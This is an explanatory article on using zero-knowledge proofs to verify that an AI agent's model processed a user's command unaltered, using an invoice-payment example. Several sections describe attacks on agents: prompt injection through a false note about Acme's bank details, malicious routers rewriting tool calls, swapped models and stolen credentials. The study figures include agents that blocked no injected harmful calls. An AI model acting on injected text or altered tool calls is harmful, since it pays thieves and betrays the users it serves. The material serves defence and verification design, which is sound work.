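# Using zero-knowledge proofs to verify that an AI system executed a user's command as given

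## What a zero-knowledge proof is and how a language model answers a command

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s for statements about numbers. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, so that users can check that the promised model processed their command and no other. A command here means the exact text a user sends, along with any attachments.

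Users normally have no way to check this, because they see only the text that comes back. They reach a model through its provider, the organisation that runs it, and often through an intermediary, such as a router that relays commands to several providers. An intermediary can change the command on the way. In *NanoZK*, which presents a proof system for language models, Zhaohui Wang (2026) notes that a provider can swap in a cheaper model, lower the precision of the model's numbers, or return a stored answer without the user noticing.

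### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. "Pay the March invoice" might become four or five tokens. A table then replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and another rule encodes the token's position in the text.

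The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main steps. The first, attention, mixes information between tokens. If X is the matrix of all the vectors, the layer multiplies it by three matrices to get Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V, and then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where d_k is the width of the vectors in Q and K, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. Each token's new vector is therefore a blend of information from the tokens it can draw on. The second step, the feed-forward step, treats every token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed curve to each number, and multiplies by another matrix. Between the steps the layer rescales the numbers and adds each result to what came in. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, take this design as the standard one for proofs about language models.

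The numbers in those matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and answering a command does not change them. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has about 124 million weights in 12 layers, and one pass through it takes more than 100 million multiplications. DeepSeek-V3, which Yunxiao Wang adapted for proofs in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), has 671 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

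The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a decoding rule uses the scores to select the next token. The simplest rule picks the token with the highest score. Most services instead turn the scores into probabilities and draw a token at random according to them. The software adds the selected token to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

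The random draw can be repeated in a later check because computers draw "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. In the deployments that Gong and colleagues consider, the provider commits to a public seed. The arithmetic must also round the same way every time, which is one reason proof systems usually work with integers. With weights, settings, input and seed all fixed, the reply follows from a long but ordinary calculation, and cryptographers have methods for proving that a calculation was done correctly.

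The input to that calculation usually includes more than the command. Providers commonly add a hidden prompt, which the user does not see, with instructions about tone, forbidden subjects or available tools. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that names an outside program and the values to pass to it, such as a bank's payment interface, an account number and an amount. The model only produces this text. Separate software reads it, contacts the bank and adds the bank's answer to the token sequence, and the model continues from there. The transcript of the run is the full sequence of command, hidden prompt, tool results and model output. A proof about the model's arithmetic covers how the model got from one token to the next, but does not by itself show whether the bank moved the money.

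### Proofs as a conversation

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) introduces proofs of computation with the example of a business that stores its data with a cloud company and asks the company to run a program on it. The business cannot practically repeat the work, so it asks the company a series of unpredictable questions and accepts the result only if all the answers are consistent. The company is the prover and the business is the verifier.

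Zero-knowledge proofs go back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), whose first version appeared in 1985. They observed that an ordinary proof usually reveals more than the truth of the theorem. For example, a prover can show that a network has a route through every point exactly once by presenting the route, but the verifier then learns the route. They asked how little a prover could reveal if the verifier could toss coins, ask questions and accept a very small chance of error.

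One of their examples can be shown with remainders after division by 7. The squares of 1 to 6 leave only the remainders 1, 2 and 4, so 3 is not a square "modulo 7". Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier of this. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks a random number z from 1 to 6. It sends the remainder of z² on heads and of 3z² on tails, and the prover must say how the coin landed. Heads always gives 1, 2 or 4 and tails always gives 3, 5 or 6, so the prover is right every time. If the prover had falsely claimed that 2 is a non-square, the verifier would send the remainder of 2z² on tails. Both sides of the coin would then give 1, 2 or 4, and the prover could only guess. The probability of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million. The verifier could work out the answer alone for 7, but it has no known practical way to do so for a number hundreds of digits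 long whose factors it does not know.

The example shows the properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with negligible probability, whatever the prover does.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

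The coin protocol is complete and sound, but it is not zero-knowledge. An honest verifier already knows how its coin fell, so it learns nothing from the prover's answers. A dishonest verifier could skip the coin, send the number 42 and learn whether 42 is a square, which it could not have computed alone. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call a protocol zero-knowledge only if every verifier, including one that breaks the rules, could have produced a matching record of the conversation without the prover's help. They gave a repaired protocol that meets this definition.

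*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, then extended the idea far beyond number theory by showing that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that anyone can check quickly given the right extra data, which cryptographers call the witness. The statement "These weights turn this command into this reply" is in NP because anyone who has the weights can run the model and check the reply.

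### Hashes, commitments and the statement about a model

The verifier does not hold the weights, so it needs a way to bind the prover to one set of them. The main tool for this is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 32 bytes. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output, or to recover an unknown random input from its output.

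A commitment is a short value that a party publishes in advance to bind itself to some data without revealing the data. Publishing a hash of the data binds the party because it cannot later produce different data with the same hash. But a hash alone does not always hide the data. If the data is either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches, so commitment schemes mix in a random value.

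When the data is large, the party commits to it with a tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree. The party splits the data in half, applies the same method to each half, and hashes the two results together (Kalai, 2024, *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments (SNARGs) for NP*). The hash at the top of the tree is the commitment. To reveal one item, the party supplies that item and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. A tree over 671 billion numbers has 40 levels, so revealing one number requires 40 hashes, which total 1,280 bytes with SHA-256.

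With these pieces the claim about a model takes a precise form. In the arrangement that Gong and colleagues describe, the public statement has four parts: the architecture A (the number, width and type of the layers), the input x, the output y, and the commitment Com(W) to the weights. The witness consists of the weights W and whatever intermediate values the proof system needs. The provider sends a proof π, and the user runs

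Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π),

which returns either "accept" or "reject". Acceptance ties the output to the weights behind the commitment. It does not tie those weights to any model the user has heard of, unless someone has linked the commitment to that model by other means.

The proof must also show that the prover knows the weights, not just that matching weights exist. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 values and vastly more possible sets of weights, so some set almost certainly matches any given value, even if no one could ever find it. Thaler makes the same point with a password. A hash that Alice has published identifies her only if she shows that she knows a matching password. Proof systems with this stronger guarantee have "of knowledge" in their names.

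### From a conversation to a file

A conversation convinces only the verifier who took part in it. If a user shows a court a record of the questions and answers, the court cannot tell whether the user and the provider agreed on the questions beforehand. The provider would also have to hold a new conversation with everyone who wanted to check.

Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *How To Prove Yourself*, removed the conversation. They were designing smart cards that prove their holder's identity, and they noticed that the verifier's random questions contain no information. The questions matter only because the prover cannot predict them, so a suitable function can take the verifier's place. The method works for protocols in which the verifier sends nothing but openly random values, which rules out the example with the secret coin. It runs as follows:

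1. The prover writes its first message, α₁.
2. It hashes the statement together with α₁ and treats the result, β₁, as the verifier's first question.
3. It answers with α₂, hashes the statement, α₁ and α₂ to get the next question, and goes on in this way to the end.
4. It puts its own messages into a file. Anyone who receives the file recomputes the hashes and makes the checks that the verifier would have made.

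The security depends on what is hashed. Thaler describes two simpler schemes that fail. In the first, the prover chooses the questions itself, so it can choose convenient ones. In the second, the questions are hashes of the round numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. These are random enough, but the prover can compute them all in advance and tailor its messages to them. If each question instead depends on the message before it, any change to the message produces a new, unpredictable question. The hash must also include the statement being proved. Orrù and Yun (2026) warn in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft specification of the method, that it is "notoriously easy" to get wrong.

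Using a hash function to generate the questions gives a forger one real advantage: it can try a million first messages on its own computer and submit the one that works. Fiat and Shamir had judged a one-in-a-million (2⁻²⁰) chance of success low enough for a card reader, where the forger loses the card after a failed attempt. For hash-generated questions, they lowered the acceptable chance to 2⁻⁷². Current systems go much lower, and NanoZK's bound for a 32-layer model is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

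Some protocols also become insecure when a cheating prover can practice in private. Kalai describes one that relies on many weak rounds in sequence. The prover can retry the first round until the hash produces a question it has prepared for, then do the same for each later round, so the total work is the sum of the rounds' difficulties rather than their product. Protocols don't have this weakness if each round gives the prover almost no chance of rescuing a false claim.

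Even then, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could keep trying until a false proof passed. Specialists call a proof with this limitation an "argument". The usual security analysis also assumes the hash function is perfectly random, which no real function is.

### What makes a SNARK short

SNARK stands for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short, and most designs use the Fiat–Shamir method to make it non-interactive. A full record of one model run would contain an enormous number of intermediate values, and sending them all would save the user no work. The prover instead commits to the record and opens it only at the few places needed to answer the questions.

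A few spot checks on raw data would miss a single wrong number among billions, so the prover first rewrites the record as a polynomial, an expression like 3t² + 5t + 1 but far longer. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is about a million and the verifier picks a point at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, the probability that two different polynomials agree there is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Comparing them at that one point is therefore almost as good as comparing them everywhere. Techniques such as the sumcheck protocol reduce checking a whole calculation to comparisons of this kind.

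A proof can be much smaller than the model it covers. Gong and colleagues cite a proof of about 200 kilobytes from zkLLM, an earlier system, for a model with 13 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 26 gigabytes, about 130,000 times as much. Only the verifier is spared work, because the prover still has to run the model and then do a lot of extra computation. zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to produce that proof.

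### Checking cheaply and keeping secrets

Short proofs and proofs that keep data secret are different things, although people often call both "ZK". In *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*, an article on the site of the venture investor a16z crypto, Thaler explains that succinctness concerns how much work the verifier must do, while zero knowledge concerns the privacy of the prover's data. He warns that a developer may pick a software library because its description includes "ZK" and then leak the data it was meant to protect. Designers can usually build a succinct proof first and add zero knowledge afterwards.

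A provider with closed weights needs zero knowledge because the weights are expensive to train and are its main asset, so it will not accept a proof from which a customer could recover parts of them. Private data creates the same need even when the weights are public. For example, an auditor may have to confirm that a medical AI assistant ran correctly on a patient's file without reading the file. NanoZK allows this by giving the auditor only a commitment to the input.

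If the model's weights are open and the verifier may see the command, the proof doesn't need to hide anything. The user could download the model and repeat the run, so a succinct proof only saves them hardware and time. A public rule, such as a program that rejects any payment above a published limit, doesn't need to be hidden either. If the payment details are also public, a SNARK without zero knowledge is enough, and if the program is small, the user can run it themselves without a proof.

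Zero knowledge protects only the prover's secrets, by hiding them from the verifier. The provider, which is the prover here, still reads the full command because it has to run the model on it. Hiding the command from the provider requires other tools, such as encryption that allows computation on encrypted text. Zero knowledge also doesn't hide anything in the public statement. That statement includes the reply, so a competitor who collects enough replies can still learn how the model behaves.

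## Deciding what has to be proved

Suppose a user gives this command to an AI agent, a program that lets a language model use outside tools: "Pay invoice 4417, 250 euros, to Acme, if the delivery is marked received." The agent has to look up the delivery in one system and, if it is marked received, instruct a bank to pay. The user then reads that the payment has gone through. Before anyone can prove that the agent executed the command as given, they have to define what that means, because the command passes through several organisations' systems and different things can go wrong in each.

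### The path of the command

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software sends the whole conversation again for every new step. With a router between the user and the provider, the invoice takes this course:

1. The app on the user's device sends the command to the router, along with its own instructions and a list of available tools. The router forwards everything to the provider.
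2. The provider adds its hidden prompt and runs the model, which outputs a tool call asking for the delivery status. The router passes this back to the app.
3. The app queries the delivery system, which returns "received".
4. The app sends the conversation so far, including that answer, through the router again. The model outputs a second tool call, for a payment of 250 euros to Acme.
5. The app sends the payment to the bank, which returns a confirmation.
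6. The app sends the conversation a third time, and the model writes the message that the user reads.

The router therefore handles six messages, three in each direction, and can read them all despite encryption. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes routers with hardware that attests to the software they run, explains that an ordinary router ends the user's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. Between the two connections, it holds every message as plain text. Messages can also pass through several routers. A reseller may buy access from an aggregator that itself uses another router, and the user's app has only the address of the first router.

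Each party on the path can change something different:

| Party | What it could change | Possible effect on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| App | The command before it leaves the device, or the action after the reply arrives | The app reports a payment it never sent |
| Router | Any message in either direction, and the choice of model | The condition about the delivery disappears, or the money goes to another account |
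| Provider | The model, its settings, the hidden prompt, and how much of the conversation the model receives | A weaker model overlooks the condition |
| Model | Nothing in transit, but it can misread the command | The agent pays another company with a similar name |
| Delivery system and bank | Their own records and answers | The record shows "received" for goods that never came |

The provider has the most varied options. Besides using the swapped models, lower precision and stored answers already mentioned, it could save money by skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of the conversation or shortening the model's reasoning, as Song (2026) notes in the paper on *FlashProve-Next*, a proof system for commercial model services.

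Routers are easy to add. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, examined 25 popular agents and chat programs and found that 23 could work through a router because they accepted the user's own access key or a custom address for the model. This figure doesn't measure how many people use routers.

### A changed decision and a changed reply

Two attacks could send the 250 euros to a stranger. In one, somebody adds a note to the delivery record falsely stating that Acme has new bank details. The model treats the note as an instruction and outputs a payment to the new account. This is prompt injection, in which outside text influences the model's output. In the other, the model outputs the correct payment, but a router changes the account number before the app receives it.

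Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, make the same distinction. Training a model to resist malicious instructions can help against prompt injection, but it cannot help when the model answers correctly and its reply is then altered. Luo and colleagues call this weakness, in which an agent executes the tool call it receives without checking that the model produced it, the "response-path integrity gap". In their tests with five models, direct prompt injection redirected the agent on 42.6% of tasks and altered replies did so on 89.1%. They warn against comparing the two rates directly, because only a prompt injection has to persuade the model.

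A proof of the model's run would pass after a prompt injection, because the model did produce the wrong payment from the text it received. The proof would fail after a router's alteration, because the app holds a tool call that the model never produced.

### How often routers interfere

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for altered tool calls in 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes their procedure. The researchers ran an agent in a sealed test environment, sent its tasks through each router, executed every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious network connections and file changes. They counted a router as malicious only if it had turned a tool call into an attacker's command or software package. One paid router and eight free ones had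 done so, about 2% of the total. Two of the free routers hid their behaviour. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests, and the other acted only in certain sessions that ran without user approval.

Some routers stole credentials or money instead of altering messages. The researchers planted Amazon cloud credentials in the traffic, and those sent through 17 free routers were later used. One router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. No proof about the model's reply would reveal such theft, because a router can copy a password and still deliver every message intact.

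The 2% figure does not describe routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and it excluded routers that companies run for themselves. The true share within the sample could also be higher, since a malicious router waiting for a trigger that the tests did not set off would have looked honest. Even an honest operator's router can be compromised. In March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, and gained access to every request and response on the affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Liu and colleagues also set up weakly protected routers as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. In 401 of the 440 coding sessions the decoys carried, tool calls were executed without asking the user.

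In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 routers, which they call relays, that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They found no malicious additions but several other problems. They asked each model 25 questions five times, through the relay and through the official service, and compared the share of correct answers. Seven of the ten low-price relays differed from the official service on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official one answered all of them.

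The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven changed status, so a relay that passes once may fail later. The test also misses partial substitution. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution in only 4% of simulations.

The study also found that four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while three relays reported more than 4,400. Either a hidden prompt added to the model's input or false accounting would explain the difference, and the user cannot tell which occurred. One of the five demonstrably charged for the extra tokens.

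Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 replies to programming and setup requests and found no malicious additions. This is consistent with the earlier survey, because if 2% of relays altered tool calls, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The requests were also short and harmless, and the researchers executed none of the returned commands, so the test would not have triggered a relay programmed to act only in long or unsupervised sessions.

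Evidence of swapped models goes back further. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise models by their answers and applied it to ten commercial routers. It recognised 97% of official GPT-5 responses as GPT-5, but only 13% of those from one router and 35% of those from another. They also tested whether the model remembered a user's preference over 25 turns. Near the end, the official GPT-4o recalled it in all five trials, but through one router it was recalled in only one trial. The router may have switched models or silently cut the start of the conversation. For an agent, such a cut could remove the condition in the user's command.

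In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three. Eleven of the 24 models on offer failed an identity check based on their answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a medical exam fell from 84% to about 37%. All these tests rely on a model's behaviour, which a changed prompt or setting can also alter. Zhang and colleagues stress that even a match with a different model does not prove which one ran.

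None of these surveys shows whether an agent would notice an altered tool call. Fu and colleagues tested this in July 2026 using their own router and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 harmful tool calls and inserted each into three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. The agents blocked none of them. Some agents had an automatic review switched on, but the review requests passed through the same router. A list of approved websites and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the harmful calls. A second model, contacted without going through the router, stopped 39% to 64%. Both also interfered with normal work, and up to 44% of the calls the list blocked were harmless.

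These runs suggest that users would often miss tampering, because the share of tasks the agents completed fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points when the router interfered. The runs did not include a person approving each step, and they didn't measure how common tampering is.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Executed as given" combines four claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. **The command arrived unaltered.** This fails if a router removes "if the delivery is marked received".
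2. **The committed model produced this output from the command.** This fails if the provider runs a cheaper model than the one it committed to, or if a router edits the payment on its way back.
3. **The reported tool results and actions are real.** This fails if the app displays a confirmation that the bank never sent.
4. **The outcome is what the user meant.** This fails if the agent pays the wrong Acme.

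A claim is suitable for a proof if it can be written as a fixed calculation that checks a public statement against a witness. To prove that a command was unaltered, the calculation checks that the model's input equals the text the user sent. The user's device can enforce this by checking the proof against its own copy of the command. If a router changed 250 euros to 2,500, the provider's proof would cover the altered text, and a check against the original would fail. An auditor who isn't allowed to read the command can compare commitments instead.

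### The model's run as a relation

The claim about the model needs more care. It connects four public values:

- m, the model commitment
- x, the command and everything the app sent with it
- y, the reply
- n, a nonce, which is a fresh random value that the user's software picks for this request

The provider keeps the witness secret. It consists of:

- W, the weights
- p, the hidden prompt
- r, the hidden reasoning, which is text that the model generates before its reply and the provider withholds
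- s, the random value that the provider mixed into the commitment

Let u be the full token sequence, with p, x, r and y joined in that order. The relation R(m, x, y, n; W, p, r, s) holds if

m = Com(W, p; s)

and if every token uₜ that belongs to r or y satisfies

uₜ = Next(W, u₁ … uₜ₋₁, n).

The function Next runs the model once and then applies the decoding rule, with n as the seed for any random draws. The first equation ties the weights and the hidden prompt to the published commitment. The second requires each generated token to follow from the tokens before it. The provider proves that it knows a witness that satisfies both equations.

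The measurements above show that x has to be the complete request, including the app's instructions, the list of tools and the permissions, and that the reply y has to include the tool calls as well as the readable text. If x contained only the sentence the user typed, a relay could add thousands of tokens of its own instructions or ignore a setting that switches tools off, and the proof would still pass. Song's system also fixes how software encodes the request, so that a missing field and an empty one count as different inputs. If y left out the tool calls, which an agent acts on, a router could change an account number in them while leaving a reassuring sentence about Acme untouched.

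The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old reply and its proof. Suppose the user sends the invoice command on Monday, before the delivery, and again on Thursday. Without a nonce, the provider or a router could answer Thursday's command with Monday's reply and its valid proof. The nonce makes Monday's proof fail on Thursday, because the prover generated the verifier's questions by hashing the whole statement, including Monday's nonce.

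Paying the invoice takes three runs of the model, and the relation has to hold for each one. The runs must also be linked, so the input to the second has to contain the original command, the model's first tool call and the delivery system's answer. Song's statement includes a session identifier, values that link each run to the one before, and the token counts that determine the bill. It is otherwise looser than the relation above, because it allows a publicly stated share of the computation and of the tokens to deviate.

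### Tool results and what the user meant

The relation doesn't show where the word "received" came from. If the app or a router forged the delivery system's answer, the model would still compute the correct next token from it. The claim about tools therefore needs its own evidence, which must come from the outside service. For the invoice, the statement would be that the delivery system's server sent "received" for number 4417 in this session, and that the bank's server then confirmed a payment of 250 euros to a particular account.

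*Binding Agent ID* (2025) sets out a way to combine such statements. If q is the user's question or the last tool result, a the model's response and o the output of the tool, the state after turn t is

Sₜ = (Sₜ₋₁, qₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

Each turn has a proof that the agent's program read the response correctly, executed the tool call and computed a hash of the new state. *Binding Agent ID* relies on zkTLS, a family of methods for proving what a website or online service sent over an encrypted connection, to authenticate responses from outside services, including those from the model. Because each state contains the previous one, swapping the delivery answer later would change every hash that follows.

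In this claim, "real" means only that the named server sent the message. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee. If a warehouse worker ticks the wrong box, the delivery system's answer is authentic but wrong. The false note about Acme's bank details is also authentic, because it came from the genuine delivery system. The model produced a payment from that note, so the first three claims all hold even though the money goes to a thief.

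What the user meant cannot be written as a statement of this kind, because no fixed calculation decides it. The command doesn't give an account number, and the bank may list both "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Logistics". It also doesn't say whether to pay if half the goods have arrived, or if a colleague paid the same invoice yesterday. The user probably has an answer to each question, but it isn't in any data that a prover could supply. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) makes the related point that a model can state a falsehood confidently even when its computation has no errors, and that a proof of that computation will pass.

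A second model could judge whether the payment matched the command, and the provider could prove that this model answered "yes". That proof would again only show which output a model produced, and the second model could misread the command too. To make the proof cover more of what they meant, the user can write some of it as exact rules, for example "at most 250 euros, only to this account number, and only once for invoice 4417". A program can check those rules and the provider can prove the result, but the user still has to decide whether the rules are the right ones.

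## Fixing the command, the model and the settings in advance

A valid proof gives the user little assurance if the request, nonce or model commitment in its public statement is ambiguous, or if the provider can choose one of them after reading the command. The user's software and the provider therefore have to agree beforehand on how to encode a command as an exact string of bytes, what text the provider may add to it, and which model and settings the commitment covers.

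### Encoding the command

The request that reaches a model consists of many fields, including the user's sentence, the app's instructions, the list of tools and any attachments. Software has to join these fields into one string before hashing them, and simply joining them loses the boundaries between fields, so different requests can produce the same string. In a payment form, for example, invoice number 4417 with the amount 250 becomes "4417250", and so does invoice number 44 with the amount 17250. The two requests have the same hash, so a signature or proof made for one is also valid for the other.

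Writing each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity. The first request becomes "4:44173:250" and the second "2:445:17250". A program that reads "4:" takes the next four characters as the first field, so it can split each string in only one way. The encoding in Song's FlashProve-Next also records each field's type and the order of lists. It keeps the exact Unicode characters, because two characters can look identical and still become different tokens. It identifies an image by its bytes and by the version of the software that prepares the image for the model.

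Designers can easily overlook field lengths. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tie a payment authorisation to its purpose with the hash

SHA256(task.id ∥ agent.id ∥ merchant.id ∥ scope),

where ∥ means joining. The formula includes no lengths. If the identifiers can vary in length, task 1 with agent 23 gives the same hash as task 12 with agent 3. Identifiers of a fixed length would avoid the problem.

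The opposite fault occurs when the same data can be written in several ways. Most web services exchange data in a text format called JSON, which allows fields in any order and extra spaces between them. If one system stores the amount before the payee and another reverses them, the hash changes and a genuine signature fails verification. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a standard for purchases by AI agents, therefore requires one way of writing the data, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. A record of a user's consent needs this because it may pass through several companies' systems before someone checks it months later, while an ordinary web request doesn't because the receiver checks it immediately over the same connection.

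### Signing the command

A user who checks the proof personally doesn't need to sign anything, because their device can compare the proof with its own copy of the command. A bank or a court has no such copy, and a hash doesn't show who made it, so the user's device adds a digital signature, computed from the encoded command and a private key that never leaves the device. Only that key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. According to *Binding Agent ID*, this step is needed because, although people can implicitly trust ordinary software on their own computer, outsiders dealing with an agent need evidence that its user authorised the action.

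The closest existing examples of a user-signed command are payment mandates. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, describes them as signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. In 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which sets out such mandates. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and the companies that handle the money receive a Payment Mandate.

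When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs a description of the purchase, with items and prices.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and puts a hash of the merchant's signed description in each.
3. A "Trusted Surface", a screen whose software may not use a language model, shows the contents to the user and obtains a signature.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the hashes.

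The shared hash ties the payment to one purchase, so the agent can't use the mandate for another. AP2 also requires merchants to use a signature method that includes fresh randomness. Without that randomness, someone who saw only the hash could identify the purchase by hashing likely ones until one matched.

If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates that contain limits and the agent's public key. The agent later fills in a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase and signs it with its own key. The companies that receive it check that the purchase stays within the limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

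For the invoice, an open mandate might allow one payment of up to 250 euros to Acme before Friday. The delivery condition is harder to include. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but each needs a fixed data format and an algorithm for evaluating it. The user therefore signs checkable limits that the agent has drafted from the command. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign on the user's behalf if the merchant and the payment companies trust that provider. The signature then shows only that the provider says the user agreed.

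*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. In one of the eight, false text from a merchant or a tool misleads the agent while it drafts the mandate, and the user or the agent then signs the wrong terms. The signature is valid, and every later check passes. The Trusted Surface helps only if the user reads the terms and notices the error.

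Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. Signed mandates therefore have a published design and sample code, but there is little experience of using them day to day. The card industry is at a similar stage. In October 2026 EMVCo, which maintains chip card standards, was still developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

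Combining a mandate with a zero-knowledge proof also verifies the model's run, which a mandate alone can't do. If the user signs the hash of the request and the provider proves that the committed model produced the payment from that same request, a bank can check both the signature and the proof.

### Nonces against replay

A nonce in the public statement prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as the answer to a new request. Song requires the user's software to generate a new nonce of at least 128 random bits for each request. Someone who sent a billion requests would have a chance of about one in 10²¹ of using the same nonce twice. The software only has to check that the proof contains the nonce it has just sent, and can then delete the nonce.

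A bank that receives a signed payment command didn't choose the nonce, so it must keep a list of the nonces it has already accepted. Otherwise a router could copy a signed order for 250 euros and submit it twice. Putting an expiry date in each command keeps the list short, because the bank can delete a nonce once its command has expired.

Lan and colleagues tested this defence in a simulation. A checker that followed the AP2 rules of the time, verifying only signatures and expiry dates, stopped none of the repeated or redirected mandates. Their own checker also compared the context hash and accepted each nonce only once. It stopped all of them, which is unsurprising because it was designed to stop exactly these attacks. Each check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second, so the test does show that the defence adds little delay.

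AP2 version 0.2 added protection against replay, including a rule that an agent may not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. The rule works only if the agent obeys it, yet AP2 treats agents as potential attackers. Aviv and colleagues therefore list a separate requirement that the companies receiving mandates reject reused ones themselves and track the total spent. They rate replay as slightly more serious when one user's task is divided among several agents, because the agents could all use the same mandate at once.

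In FlashProve-Next, the provider contributes a second nonce of 256 bits. It derives the random draws for the reply from this nonce, other values, and a secret sampling key fixed in the model commitment. This prevents customers from forcing the same draws repeatedly and comparing the replies to slightly different commands to learn about the model's hidden scores. The provider's nonce has to be random because a counter would reveal how many requests other customers had sent in the meantime. The provider could still try several nonces and keep the reply it prefers, which Song's guarantee does not exclude.

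### Linking the turns of a conversation

A separate nonce for each of the invoice's three runs doesn't show that they belong together. Song links them with a value called a state anchor. Leaving out a fixed label and a version number, the anchor after turn i is

Sᵢ = H(mᵢ, session, i, Sᵢ₋₁, H(xᵢ), H(yᵢ), H(hᵢ), rᵢ).

Here H is a hash function, mᵢ is the model commitment in force, xᵢ is the request and yᵢ is the reply. The term hᵢ is the hidden history, such as hidden reasoning that the model needs again in the next turn, and rᵢ is a random value that prevents anyone from guessing the history from the anchor. The provider encrypts hᵢ and sends it to the user's app, which returns it with the next request, so the provider doesn't have to store it.

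The proof for each turn opens the previous anchor and checks that the session, the turn number and the history match it. If a router removed "if the delivery is marked received" from the conversation before the second run, the history would no longer match the first anchor, so the provider could not produce a valid proof for that run.

A design like this can easily become circular, because the anchor contains a hash of the reply and is also sent to the user with that reply. Song avoids this by splitting the reply into a core, which holds the text, the tool calls and the token counts, and an envelope, which holds the anchor, the provider's nonce and the encrypted history. The hash covers only the core.

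Valid links still allow a conversation to branch. Suppose the delivery system returns "not received" and the model declines to pay. An intermediary could go back to the first anchor, submit "received" instead, and obtain a payment. Both branches would have valid proofs. The user's device can detect the second branch only if it has kept the latest anchor it verified and requires the next turn to continue from it. A device that has lost that anchor, or a second device that never had it, can't detect the branch.

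### Text that the provider adds

Providers add a hidden prompt to almost every command, so "without modification" can only mean that the user's tokens appear unchanged at a defined place in the input and that the added text is the text the provider committed to. The commitment includes a template that sets where each part goes, and a proof can establish both conditions by showing that the provider filled in the template correctly.

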